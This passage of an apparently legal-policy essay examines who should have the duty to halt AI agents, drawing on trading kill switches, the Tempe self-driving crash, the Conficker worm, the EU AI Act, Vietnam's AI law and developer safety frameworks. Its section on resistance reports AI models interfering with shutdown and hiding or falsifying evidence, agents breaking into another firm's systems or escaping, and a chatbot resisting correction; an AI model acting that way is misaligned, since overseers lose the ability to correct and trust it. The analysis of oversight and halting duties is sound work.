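The EU rules for trading algorithms are more specific. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one program's orders and leave the rest.

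This article requires an ability, but other articles specify who is responsible. A firm following them would have known whom to call at 9:31. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk manager or independent risk-control function must monitor it in real time. They must receive automatic alerts within five seconds of the event and take remedial action where necessary. Compliance staff need either access to the kill function or constant direct contact with someone who has it.

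Knight needed to stop sending new orders. Cancelling unexecuted ones would not have been enough to save it, because exchanges were executing its orders almost as fast as they arrived. Article 15 of the European regulation requires a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat. Once a program reaches the limit, the system must disable it automatically until a designated employee switches it back on.

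That rule would suit the hotel well. If the agent's program had blocked purchasing after two identical orders in a night, the purchasing manager could have slept until morning and then decided whether the hotel needed more towels. The software handles the urgent task, so the human's decision can wait. German road law similarly lets the vehicle stop itself and has the supervisor investigate before it restarts. But the limit has to suit the job. A hotel may have good reasons to place two identical orders for bread, and a supervisor who has to approve every harmless repetition will soon do so without looking.

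### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car. She had to watch the road and take control if the unproven system failed, in a fraction of the time the German supervisor has. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

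The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it discarded its record of her movement whenever the classification changed. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay to avoid unnecessary braking, so the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

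No human can stop a car in a fifth of a second, but Vasquez's task was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had been looking down until about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB found that her phone, which was streaming a television show, had distracted her throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that she had only been listening to the show and was checking work messages.

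The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash. Its cameras filmed the drivers, but it seldom checked the footage. It also had no adequate way to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The investigators also criticised Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

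Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Her conviction is defensible, since she had agreed to watch the road and probably could have prevented the death. Treating the company's part as no crime is harder to defend, because its managers had chosen the one-second delay, the single driver and the lack of checks. Arizona's authorities asked whether each party had committed an existing offence, and those offences applied much more easily to a distracted driver than to an engineering department.

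### When the supervisor had no real chance to act

Suppose Vasquez had been watching the road, but Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked van half a second before the impact. An Arizona prosecutor would have had little to charge Vasquez with, because she would have done nothing careless. But investigators might still have looked first at her, as the person behind the wheel, and she would have had to show how little she could have done. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone".

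German law largely separates compensation from blame. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the vehicle's keeper is strictly liable for injuries and damage, and a fault in the automation generally does not excuse the keeper. The technical supervisor is liable only for a careless or intentional breach of duty. The law presumes an ordinary driver was at fault until the driver proves otherwise, but it does not presume this of a technical supervisor. An injured cyclist can therefore get compensation without showing that the supervisor should have stopped the vehicle sooner.

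If the cyclist sues the supervisor anyway, Gesetze im Internet's *Pflichtversicherungsgesetz* (1965), the compulsory insurance law, requires the vehicle's policy to cover the supervisor's liability as well as the keeper's. Insurance does not protect against criminal prosecution, but the supervisor can cite the vehicle's records. The keeper must store data whenever the supervisor intervenes and after accidents, near-accidents and malfunctions. These data include commands sent to the vehicle, its software status and any delay in the radio link, so they can help show whether an alert arrived in time.

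In Britain, the user-in-charge will not have to prove that there was too little time to respond, because the immunity covers how the vehicle drives before and during a transition demand. An insurer generally pays the injured person first and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. If the demand came too late, the authorised entity must explain its design to the regulator, which can suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. The immunity does not cover an employee in the licensed operator's control room, whose legal position will depend on the ordinary law of negligence and on regulations the government has yet to complete.

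The machinery and trading rules cover a supervisor's personal liability in less detail, but they treat a system that gives the supervisor no chance to act as defective. A manufacturer that sells a driverless forklift with a view too poor to reveal danger has broken the Machinery Regulation even before an accident. The SEC similarly held Knight responsible for lacking adequate controls and incident procedures, and brought its case against the firm alone. Knight could not have defended itself by arguing that its technicians needed more than 45 minutes to find the fault.

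If the hotel appoints a night supervisor for its agent, it can therefore borrow protections for the supervisor from Germany as well as the job title. It can accept liability to outsiders itself, insure the supervisor, and have the program stop when contact is lost or an order repeats. A supervisor with none of these protections would be in much the same position as Vasquez, and might be watching several agents at once.

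## Checking where AI differs from industrial hazards

The rules for refineries, railways and driverless cars rest on assumptions about the hazard. A refinery operator can assume that the plant will still be a single plant after the shutdown, and that it will not falsify its own pressure readings. Neither assumption is safe with an AI agent. Some differences change who should have the duty to halt, while others only make the duty harder to perform. Confusing the two could lead a hotel, for example, to replace its night supervisor when it needed a better alarm.

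### Harm that comes too fast or too gradually

Rules that rely on a human operator assume the operator has time to act between the first sign of trouble and the damage. Perez imagines an agent that sells off an investor's portfolio faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Reversing a completed trade is slow and expensive, so halting the agent afterwards recovers little.

Chemical plants have long had to manage hazards that, like AI, can act faster than people. A runaway reaction produces heat, which speeds up the reaction, sometimes too quickly for anyone in the control room to respond. That is one reason plants have automatic safety systems, and the European limit on how often a trading program may repeat itself serves the same purpose. But speed does change who should hold the duty. A supervisor can't be at fault for missing a chance to intervene that lasted half a second, so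 the duty to prevent such fast harm has to fall on whoever sets the agent's limits beforehand, usually the deployer. The supervisor keeps the slower job of finding out what happened and deciding whether to restart.

Other harm builds up from steps that each look reasonable. Suppose the hotel tells its agent to cut laundry costs. The agent switches to a cheaper detergent, lowers the washing temperature from 60 to 50 degrees, shortens the cycle and then lowers the temperature again. It has permission for every change, and a sensible manager might have approved each one. A month later, the sheets look clean but are no longer being cleaned properly. Written limits like a refinery's would be little help, because no single step would have crossed one.

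Perez considers this kind of drift more common in realistic settings than open defiance. He cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected about 95 percent of an agent's violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. That is encouraging, but someone must first decide what counts as a violation, which the hotel had not done for germs.

Drift also occurs outside AI. No single report of a cough obliged the makers of the leather spray to recall it, but the accumulated reports did. The duty is the same when harm is gradual, but it is harder to perform because the person responsible must see the running total. A supervisor who receives one approval request at a time, with no record of the earlier ones, will probably approve them all.

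### Action spread over several firms

One person has the final say over everything on an offshore platform, but nobody has that position over an AI agent whose model, program and tools run on different firms' computers, perhaps in different countries. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that requires the firms sharing a deployment to cooperate in stopping it.

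How much cooperation a halt needs depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues observe that a developer can deal with a criminal who misuses a commercial model by cutting off that customer's access. An agent that has escaped from a closed environment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, which disrupt more uninvolved people. The firm that notices the problem may also not know whose agent is causing it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face did not know whose they were.

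The platforms around Piper Alpha had a version of this problem, with three managers and one shared pipeline. A closer precedent is a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another.

### The volunteers who contained Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch weeks earlier, but many computer owners had not installed it. The worm joined millions of infected computers into a botnet, a network that its unknown creators could control remotely.

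Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, explains how Conficker's creators sent commands to infected computers. He worked for ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of names. Each day, every infected computer calculated the same list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The creators could calculate the list too, so they only had to register a few of the addresses and wait. But researchers had also worked out the calculation and could register the addresses first. For a time, a small firm called Support Intelligence did much of this with its own money, registering 500 addresses a day. In late January 2009 it asked ICANN for financial help.

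On 3 February, ICANN met Microsoft, the FBI, several researchers and the registries, which are the companies that run address endings such as .com and .org. The registries volunteered to block the worm's addresses themselves. Their contracts with ICANN had not provided for this, so ICANN's lawyers worked on waivers that would let the registries continue. A similar waiver would help the engineer at the hotel's hosting firm, whose contract arguably forbids him to suspend the agent.

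The worm's creators responded within weeks. A new version, which researchers received on 20 February, would draw on 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, under more than a hundred national and other domain endings. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, says the volunteers had less than three weeks to coordinate with over 100 countries. Some national registries refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello notes that because the list changed every day, even a one-day wait for a judge could spoil the response. At other registries, ICANN's contact details were wrong or led to someone with no authority to act. One volunteer, whom Perez quotes, said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because anyone it tried to force would have left.

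The volunteers cut off most of the channels through which the worm could receive commands, but its copies kept running. According to the Rendon Group, the volunteers thought their greatest success was preventing the worm's creators from taking control of the botnet, and their greatest failure was never cleaning the infected machines. Piscitello cites an estimate of about seven million infected computers in October 2009. Later versions of the worm could also pass files directly from one infected computer to another, without contacting any address.

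The Conficker worm weakens the claim that AI presents wholly new problems. It crossed borders and copied itself, and every countermeasure met a response, although people wrote those responses. It also shows the risk of relying on goodwill. Piscitello doubts that equally good experts would always be available at short notice, and notes that nobody has had to handle several such incidents at once. Yet he does not want formal duties to replace volunteers altogether, since some registries would refuse to join a formal scheme too.

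Dividing an agent among firms changes who should hold the duty to halt it, because one person can't do it alone. Each firm needs a duty to stop its own part when it has good reason to. One of them also has to call the others and check that the whole process has stopped. That was mostly ICANN's role in 2009, though it couldn't compel anyone.

### Copies and restarts

An industrial shutdown leaves only one machine to monitor. The train at Lac-Mégantic started moving again by itself, but it was the same train on the same track. An AI agent's program may restart automatically on another server, or several copies may have been running all along, so a person who stops one copy may wrongly believe the whole process has halted.

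If the hotel runs all the copies, having more of them only makes its duty harder to perform, because it needs an up-to-date list of what is running and someone to check every item. If other people run copies, the duty to halt each copy has to fall on the person running it. A firm that has published a model's weights cannot stop a stranger's copy, just as the owner of a computer infected with the Conficker worm could clean only that computer.

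### Danger that a bystander cannot see

A guest in the hotel's lobby cannot see twenty duplicate orders the way a passer-by can see a shirt caught in an escalator. Even people who can see a danger may be unable to stop it if they lack access. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who has no account and doesn't understand the system. Perez would require manufacturers of agent-controlled equipment to fit a clearly marked manual switch that anyone could use without a password.

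With such a switch, the escalator rule could still work for ovens and dryers, where an agent's mistake produces smoke or noise that people nearby can notice. It cannot work for orders, emails and payments, where mistakes give no such sign. If the law relied on whoever happened to be nearby to stop these processes, in practice no one would, so the lack of a sign changes who should hold the duty.

The organisation that deploys a system is often the first to notice harm. Perez says that banks, hospitals and airlines run into AI failures before the model's provider does. A hospital that uses another company's model cannot inspect it and has to rely on the provider's account, whereas an airline has engineers and flight data with which to challenge an aircraft manufacturer. The deployer's early notice of harm is a reason to give it the duty to halt its own use of a system, but its reliance on the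 provider is a reason not to expect it to know whether other users are in danger.

### Stopping when there is no obvious safe state

The engineers of a chemical plant decide in advance which valves should close when it shuts down. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that a high-risk system be able to halt in a "safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define one. It would be hard to write a general definition for agents, since the same program can order towels for one customer and schedule operations for another. If somebody halts a hotel's agent while it is moving forty guests to another hotel, it may have cancelled their old rooms without booking the new ones.

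Chemical plants, like AI agents, have no general safe state, which is why American law makes each employer write shutdown procedures for its own plant. An agent's deployer knows the task and can do the same, provided the seller explains what happens to instructions the agent has already sent. The lack of an agreed safe state therefore makes the duty harder to perform but does not move it to anyone else.

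A shutdown does more harm when other people depend on the system. Riders can use the stairs when an escalator stops, but a city cannot easily do without water. Perez imagines an agent in charge of energy supplies that diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which would take days to regain capacity. Such dependence already exists without AI. In September 2026, a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

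Hospitals and utilities have long planned for power cuts, but the American continuity rules that Perez examined for hospitals, banks and the electricity grid do not require them to be able to work without AI. He proposes a duty to maintain a minimum level of service during a halt, enough to triage patients or authorise payments.

When people depend on a system in this way, management should hold part of the duty. A night supervisor can reasonably stop a purchase of towels on her own, but she should not have to decide alone whether to shut down the system that assigns a hospital's beds, especially if nobody has prepared a substitute. The hospital's management must prepare one beforehand and decide who may order a full halt, while leaving the supervisor free to order smaller ones.

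### Systems that may act against a halt

In experiments, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and some have hidden or falsified evidence of what they had done. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

Perez regards this as the main difference between agents and all earlier machines. A train resists stopping only through its momentum. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in emissions tests, but the company's managers and engineers had arranged it. In his account, the law has always treated resistance as something to expect from people and not from machines, a distinction that doesn't hold for agents.

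But the law has also long held people responsible for others who resist their control. The boys on Brownsea Island planned their escape while the officers slept, a dog may slip its lead, and an employee who steals from the till may also falsify the accounts that would reveal the theft. Such resistance does not release the people in charge from responsibility, and a known tendency to escape is, if anything, a reason to expect more of them.

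An agent is easier to restrain than a boy or a dog in one respect, because people can revoke its program's access whatever the model outputs. This works as long as they know every account the agent can use and the agent cannot restore its own access. A company that has given an agent an administrator's password may not be sure of either condition.

The possibility of resistance therefore leaves the duty with the same firm but affects how that firm can perform it. A supervisor who can only type instructions has weak control, as Summer Yue discovered when her agent kept working through her inbox. Both the control and the records have to be somewhere the agent cannot change them. For the same reason, the German rule for driverless vehicles, under which the supervisor mostly waits for the vehicle's own alerts, is a poor model for an agent unless some of the alerts come from a separate system.

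Resistance has so far been rare outside experiments. Perez found only two examples in 1,213 reported incidents. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither closely resembles the schemes that theorists worry about. The other incidents are more useful for understanding why people fail to stop AI systems.

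### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez took his incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms in which an AI system played a part. He set aside 80 to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, assess each of the other 1,400. Both models answered whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether something could have stopped it if nothing did. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, and resolved the models' disagreements using rules he had set in advance.

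In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system. The definition of a stop was strict. In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. This counted as an incident without a stop, even though the mall withdrew its robots within days.

The system was stopped in the other 241 cases. Private organisations decided to stop it in 76, as Microsoft did when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day for producing racist messages. Government agencies stopped 58 systems, courts stopped 41, and platforms and cloud firms cut off 34. A technical mechanism inside the system, the category closest to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

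Perez also asked what had been missing when nothing stopped the system. In 340 of the 972 cases, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Of these, 506 lacked legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. One of his examples of missing authority is the risk-scoring program COMPAS. American courts kept using it in bail and sentencing decisions after critics had documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution had the job of suspending it.

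The pattern reverses for systems that carry out several steps with little supervision, which Perez calls agentic. Among these, 5 incidents lacked authority and 30 lacked technology. His published counts and percentages also make it possible to work out how often a stop was available but unused for each kind of system:

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
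|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

People stopped agentic systems in 32 percent of incidents and non-agentic systems in 18 percent. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of agentic systems or because those systems are more dangerous. In 47 of the 82 incidents where nobody stopped an agentic system, somebody had the authority and the technology to do so.

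These figures need some caution. The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91 percent of incidents and on what had stopped the system in 80 percent, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Still, the distinction between a stop that went unused and one that didn't exist depends on the feasibility question, where agreement was weakest, and there is no agreement figure for the split between authority and technology. Perez deliberately chose 24 hard incidents on which the models had agreed, re-examined them, and changed the answer in five.

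One of his rules also favours the legal explanation. He counted cases of deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as lacking authority, because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty that works across borders. He accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader who gives that more weight would move many of the 506 cases to the other column.

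The database contains only reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later, and is biased toward conspicuous harms such as deepfakes. It will seldom include cases where a supervisor stopped an agent before it did any damage. The 80 percent without a stop therefore describes reported failures, not AI systems in general.

There is even less evidence on agents like the hotel's. Of the 30 agentic incidents that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. Building a car that recognises every danger in time is hard, but revoking a purchasing account requires no new technology. The reversal is therefore good evidence about vehicles and robots but weak evidence about purchasing software.

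Even so, the 47 unused stops bear directly on who must halt a process. If the classification is roughly right, a means of stopping was available each time, and giving a particular person the duty to use it might have helped.

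## Dividing the duty among developer, deployer, user and host

Legislators have begun to include duties to halt AI systems in law, but they disagree about who should have them. The European Union relies mainly on the firm that uses a system, whereas Vietnam relies on the firms that developed and sold it. Most other AI laws do not require anyone to stop a running system, so who must do so depends on contracts and the general law on omissions.

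### The EU's stop button and the duty to suspend

The duties to halt in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems. Most of these are listed in Annex III and make sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. The rest, covered by Annex I, are safety components of regulated products such as lifts.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe halt. The provider must also explain the oversight measures in the instructions it gives the deployer. The article does not specify when the people overseeing the system should halt it.

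Article 26(5) requires a deployer to monitor the system using the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator. Perez objects that the deployer decides for itself whether it has reached this threshold, using instructions that the provider wrote. A hospital may notice that its triage system has ranked three heart-attack patients as non-urgent, but be unable to tell whether the system is faulty or still within the error rate the hospital accepted when it bought it. If the hospital suspends the system, every other hospital can go on using it.

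Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system as soon as the provider has reason to think that it breaches the Act. The duty may therefore not cover a system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. In that case, the deployer would have to suspend its own use, while the provider could leave the system running elsewhere until an authority ordered it to act.

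Article 25 can move the provider's duties to another firm. If a shop buys a general customer-service agent and then uses it to decide which customers may pay by instalments, the shop becomes the provider, because assessing people's credit is a high-risk use. It now has to supply the stop control, although another firm wrote the program and a third runs the model. A firm also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells one under its own name. Perez concludes that the duty to act can pass to the party less able to stop the system.

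The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this transfer somewhat safer. It specifies that the original provider's duty to help the new one includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A firm that refuses can be fined. Knowing how a system tends to fail would help the new provider recognise when to halt it, but the help is meant for complying with the Act in general, and the list includes nothing specific to emergencies. The original firm also owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, which gives firms a reason to put that restriction in every contract.

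None of these four duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed articles 14, 20, 25 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The articles will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A firm that sells a hiring agent in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could stay outside the rules indefinitely, though few software firms leave a product unchanged for long.

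The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, so providers still have no official description of an adequate stop button.

### Vietnam's law and the survey of forty instruments

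Under article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must promptly correct, temporarily suspend or recall a system when a serious incident occurs, and must notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help put it right. The authorities can also require a suspension.

Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national AI law he examined. It gives every party something to do, and it does not depend on a list of high-risk uses. But the duty starts only with a serious incident, when the harm may already be done. The law also requires the deployer, who is often the first to notice trouble, to report it and wait for someone else to suspend the system.

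Of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey, seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and an older Korean law. The Korean law requires firms to carry out an emergency shutdown when a government agency requests it, unless they have good cause to refuse. The other four apply to a service or somebody's use of it. Among these, China's 2023 rules require providers to stop generating illegal content once they discover it, and its 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots require providers to limit or stop the service when they find a major security threat. Korea's newer AI law lets a minister order a firm to end a breach of its safety duties.

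The seventh, California's AI Transparency Act, requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to label content as AI-generated. No American AI law in the survey requires anyone to stop a running system that is doing damage. S.B. 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down a model and every derivative they controlled, but the governor vetoed it.

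Seven in forty understates how much the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and counting them as one would make it seven in 28. Eleven others are technical standards, company policies and international codes, most of them voluntary. Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving, so the count excludes Germany's duty to deactivate a driverless vehicle. Even so, if an agent began paying out money by mistake, probably only Vietnam's law, of the seven, would require a firm to stop it, and only if the incident counted as serious.

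### What developers promise about running models

The large AI developers have published safety frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Perez examined the versions in force at the start of October 2026. Anthropic's framework commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two of the three competitive situations it considers. Google DeepMind's provides for withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. None of the three frameworks commits the developer to stopping a model that customers' agents are already using.

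Microsoft's older standard, from 2022, comes closer. It asks developers to describe how they would turn a feature off and how long the change would take to reach every copy, but it does not require them to build a way to turn the feature off.

When OpenAI had to apply its framework in August 2026, it paused only parts of its development work, for a few weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level in hacking. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted a large run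 on 28 August, after tightening security. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI's rules for processes already running are a more useful model for a duty to halt. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. One drawback is that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The rule may also be too slow for some processes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within half an hour of detecting the activity, so a process could run for an hour before anyone had to pause it, which is longer than it took to nearly ruin Knight Capital.

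For Astra's release, OpenAI added monitors that automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In its own products, the user may be able to review the action and let it continue, but when another firm's program calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes stop legitimate work, so a customer needs a plan for tasks that end halfway.

These monitors weaken the objection that a developer can only halt a model for everyone at once. But they are the company's own measures, which it can change, and its customers have no evident right to insist on them. OpenAI promised in August to bring such safeguards into its Preparedness Framework, but the April 2025 version was still current when Perez finished his survey. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November, lists monitoring and blocking safeguards among the company's measures, but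 it only describes practice.

### Control, knowledge, profit and cost

Because there are so few binding duties, a legislator or a company drafting a contract has to choose a rule for allocating the duty to halt a process. The most obvious rule is that whoever can stop the process must do so. It binds only those able to comply, and it fits the general law, which often bases a duty on control of a danger. But if control were the only test, the duty would fall on the hotel's hosting engineer, who can shut down the server but cannot tell whether an order for 4,000 towels is a mistake or is meant for a new hotel. A firm could also escape the duty by giving up control, as a developer does when it publishes a model's weights.

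If the duty fell on whoever knows or should know about the danger, the engineer would be excused. But different parties know different things, since a shop sees that it is losing money while the developer knows how the model failed for a hundred other customers.

Profit is a poor guide to who should stop an agent, because the firm that earns most from it has the strongest reason to keep it running. Perez makes the same point about developers, who know most about their models but have a large financial interest in their continued operation. Profit is a reasonable guide to who should pay for harm, however, because a firm that gains from an activity can build the cost into its price.

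Economists tend to assign the duty to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which usually gives sensible answers. A shop can cancel an agent's access to the shop's bank account in minutes, whereas withdrawing the model would interrupt work at thousands of uninvolved firms. However, which party has the lowest cost depends on the fault and the time of day, and a supervisor woken at three in the morning cannot compare costs across four companies. Somebody has to make that comparison beforehand and list by name who must act.

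The last option is to give several parties the duty at once, so that one can act if another fails. Each may wait for the others, so a shared duty needs a deadline and an order in which they must act.

These rules work better together. Each firm should be able to stop what it controls, and the firm that can stop the process at the lowest cost should probably try first. What a firm knows determines when its duty begins. Profit matters mainly for deciding who pays afterwards.

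### When making the operator liable works

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether the developer or the operator of an AI system should pay when its errors harm others. The operator is an expert, such as a doctor choosing between a safe treatment and risky surgery. The safe treatment is worth 0 to her and surgery is worth *V*. Surgery is the wrong choice with probability *q*. If she wrongly chooses it, the patient suffers harm *H*, which is greater than *V*, and she loses *d*, which represents her damaged reputation and her concern for the patient.

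Before choosing, she can consult an AI system. With probability *ρ* the system is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise its advice is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability (1 + *ρ*)/2. If it recommends surgery, the chance that surgery is nevertheless wrong is

(1 − *ρ*)*q* / [(1 + *ρ*)(1 − *q*) + (1 − *ρ*)*q*].

The doctor can check the advice at a cost, though checking does not catch every error. The developer can spend money to raise *ρ*, but the doctor cannot see how much it has spent.

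Suppose surgery is wrong for one patient in five and the system is reliable 80 percent of the time. A recommendation to operate is then wrong in about 2.7 percent of cases. Suppose also that surgery is worth 10 to the doctor, and that wrongful surgery harms the patient by 1,000 and the doctor herself by 100. If the doctor is liable for the patient's harm, her expected loss from operating without checking is about 30, so she has good reason to check or to choose the safe treatment. If the developer is liable instead, her expected loss is only 2.7, and she operates.

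For a given level of accuracy, operator liability gives the operator the right incentives. But it gives the developer no reason to improve the system, because in this model the developer invests only when it may have to pay for harm. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor. If she would not check even when liable, society loses the developer's investment and gains no supervision.

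The best liability rule can change as the technology improves. Once the technology is accurate enough, human supervision is no longer worthwhile and the developer should be liable. Before that point, improvement can do harm because operators may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Better human supervisors can also do harm, by leading the developer to invest less.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which an operator who supervises the system escapes liability and the developer pays instead. Plain operator liability is better than this rule in only a few situations, mostly those where the operator cares little about her reputation. But a court has to be able to establish whether she really checked, which is hard if she only clicked "approve".

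The model has two parties and one decision, and the operator checks before anything happens. A running agent involves more firms and thousands of actions, so the results do not apply directly. The condition about monitoring still seems to apply. A law that makes a shop liable for failing to stop its agent will prevent little harm if the shop cannot see what the agent is doing or cannot stop it.

### Developers or deployers

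The case for putting the duty chiefly on developers is that there are few of them, and each can correct a fault once for all its customers instead of leaving thousands of deployers to discover it separately. Developers also know most about how their models fail, and they can usually afford to pay damages.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability and proposes two extensions. First, courts would compensate financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Second, when a model plainly malfunctions, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The first extension could help the victims of an agent that behaved like an embezzler, but probably not those of one that misread a form. Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough, and wants a regulator or independent experts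 to ensure that developers investigate the risks.

The main objection to giving the developer this duty is that it often cannot recognise the harm. OpenAI's monitors check whether a model is exceeding its authority, but an agent that pays a mistaken refund may be doing what its deployer authorised. The text "refund approved, £80" looks the same whether or not the customer returned the goods. Monitoring every deployer's business closely enough to tell the difference would be expensive and intrusive.

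The case for giving deployers the first duty to halt an agent is strong. They choose its task, decide which accounts it can use, and are usually the first to see the damage. They can also often stop it without affecting anyone else. However, many deployers are small firms that cannot inspect a model, and some agents have no documented stop control. A firm arguably should not use an agent it cannot stop, but a small firm has little power to make a software company redesign its product.

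The better division gives the deployer the first duty to stop its own use, and requires the firms behind it to make that possible and step in when it fails. Under a similar proposal by Perez for the firms, each one that controls a place where an agent can be halted would have to maintain the ability to halt it there and do so when ordered. Before deployment, all of them would agree to a binding plan for stopping the agent.

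A user should have a duty only over what her employer lets her see and control. The host can stop almost any process it runs, so it should have a duty too, but a limited one because it rarely understands what those processes are doing. If hosts had to judge whether customers' software was behaving sensibly, cautious hosts would shut down a lot of harmless work.

### A retailer's refund agent

Suppose an online shoe retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A start-up built it on an AI lab's model and runs the agent's program on servers rented from a cloud firm. The user is the retailer's customer-service manager, who sets the refund policy and reads a daily summary. The agent can pay up to £150 per claim from the retailer's account.

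On Friday evening the start-up installs an update. The agent now treats a printed return label as proof that the shoes have come back. Customers notice and tell their friends, and by noon on Saturday the agent has paid 500 refunds, about £40,000 in total, for shoes that nobody has returned.

The warehouse staff know that few parcels have arrived, and the bank account shows the payments, but nobody at the retailer has compared the two. The start-up can see refunds rising sharply at three other shops. The laboratory sees polite, well-formed requests, and the cloud firm sees heavy server use.

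The retailer should first block the agent's payments. It can do this without anyone's consent, and the agent can still answer questions about sizes. The retailer must do this even though the start-up caused the fault, because the two can settle blame on Monday. The start-up must also act at once, since its update is causing losses at several shops. It should suspend refunds at all of them and then restore the old version.

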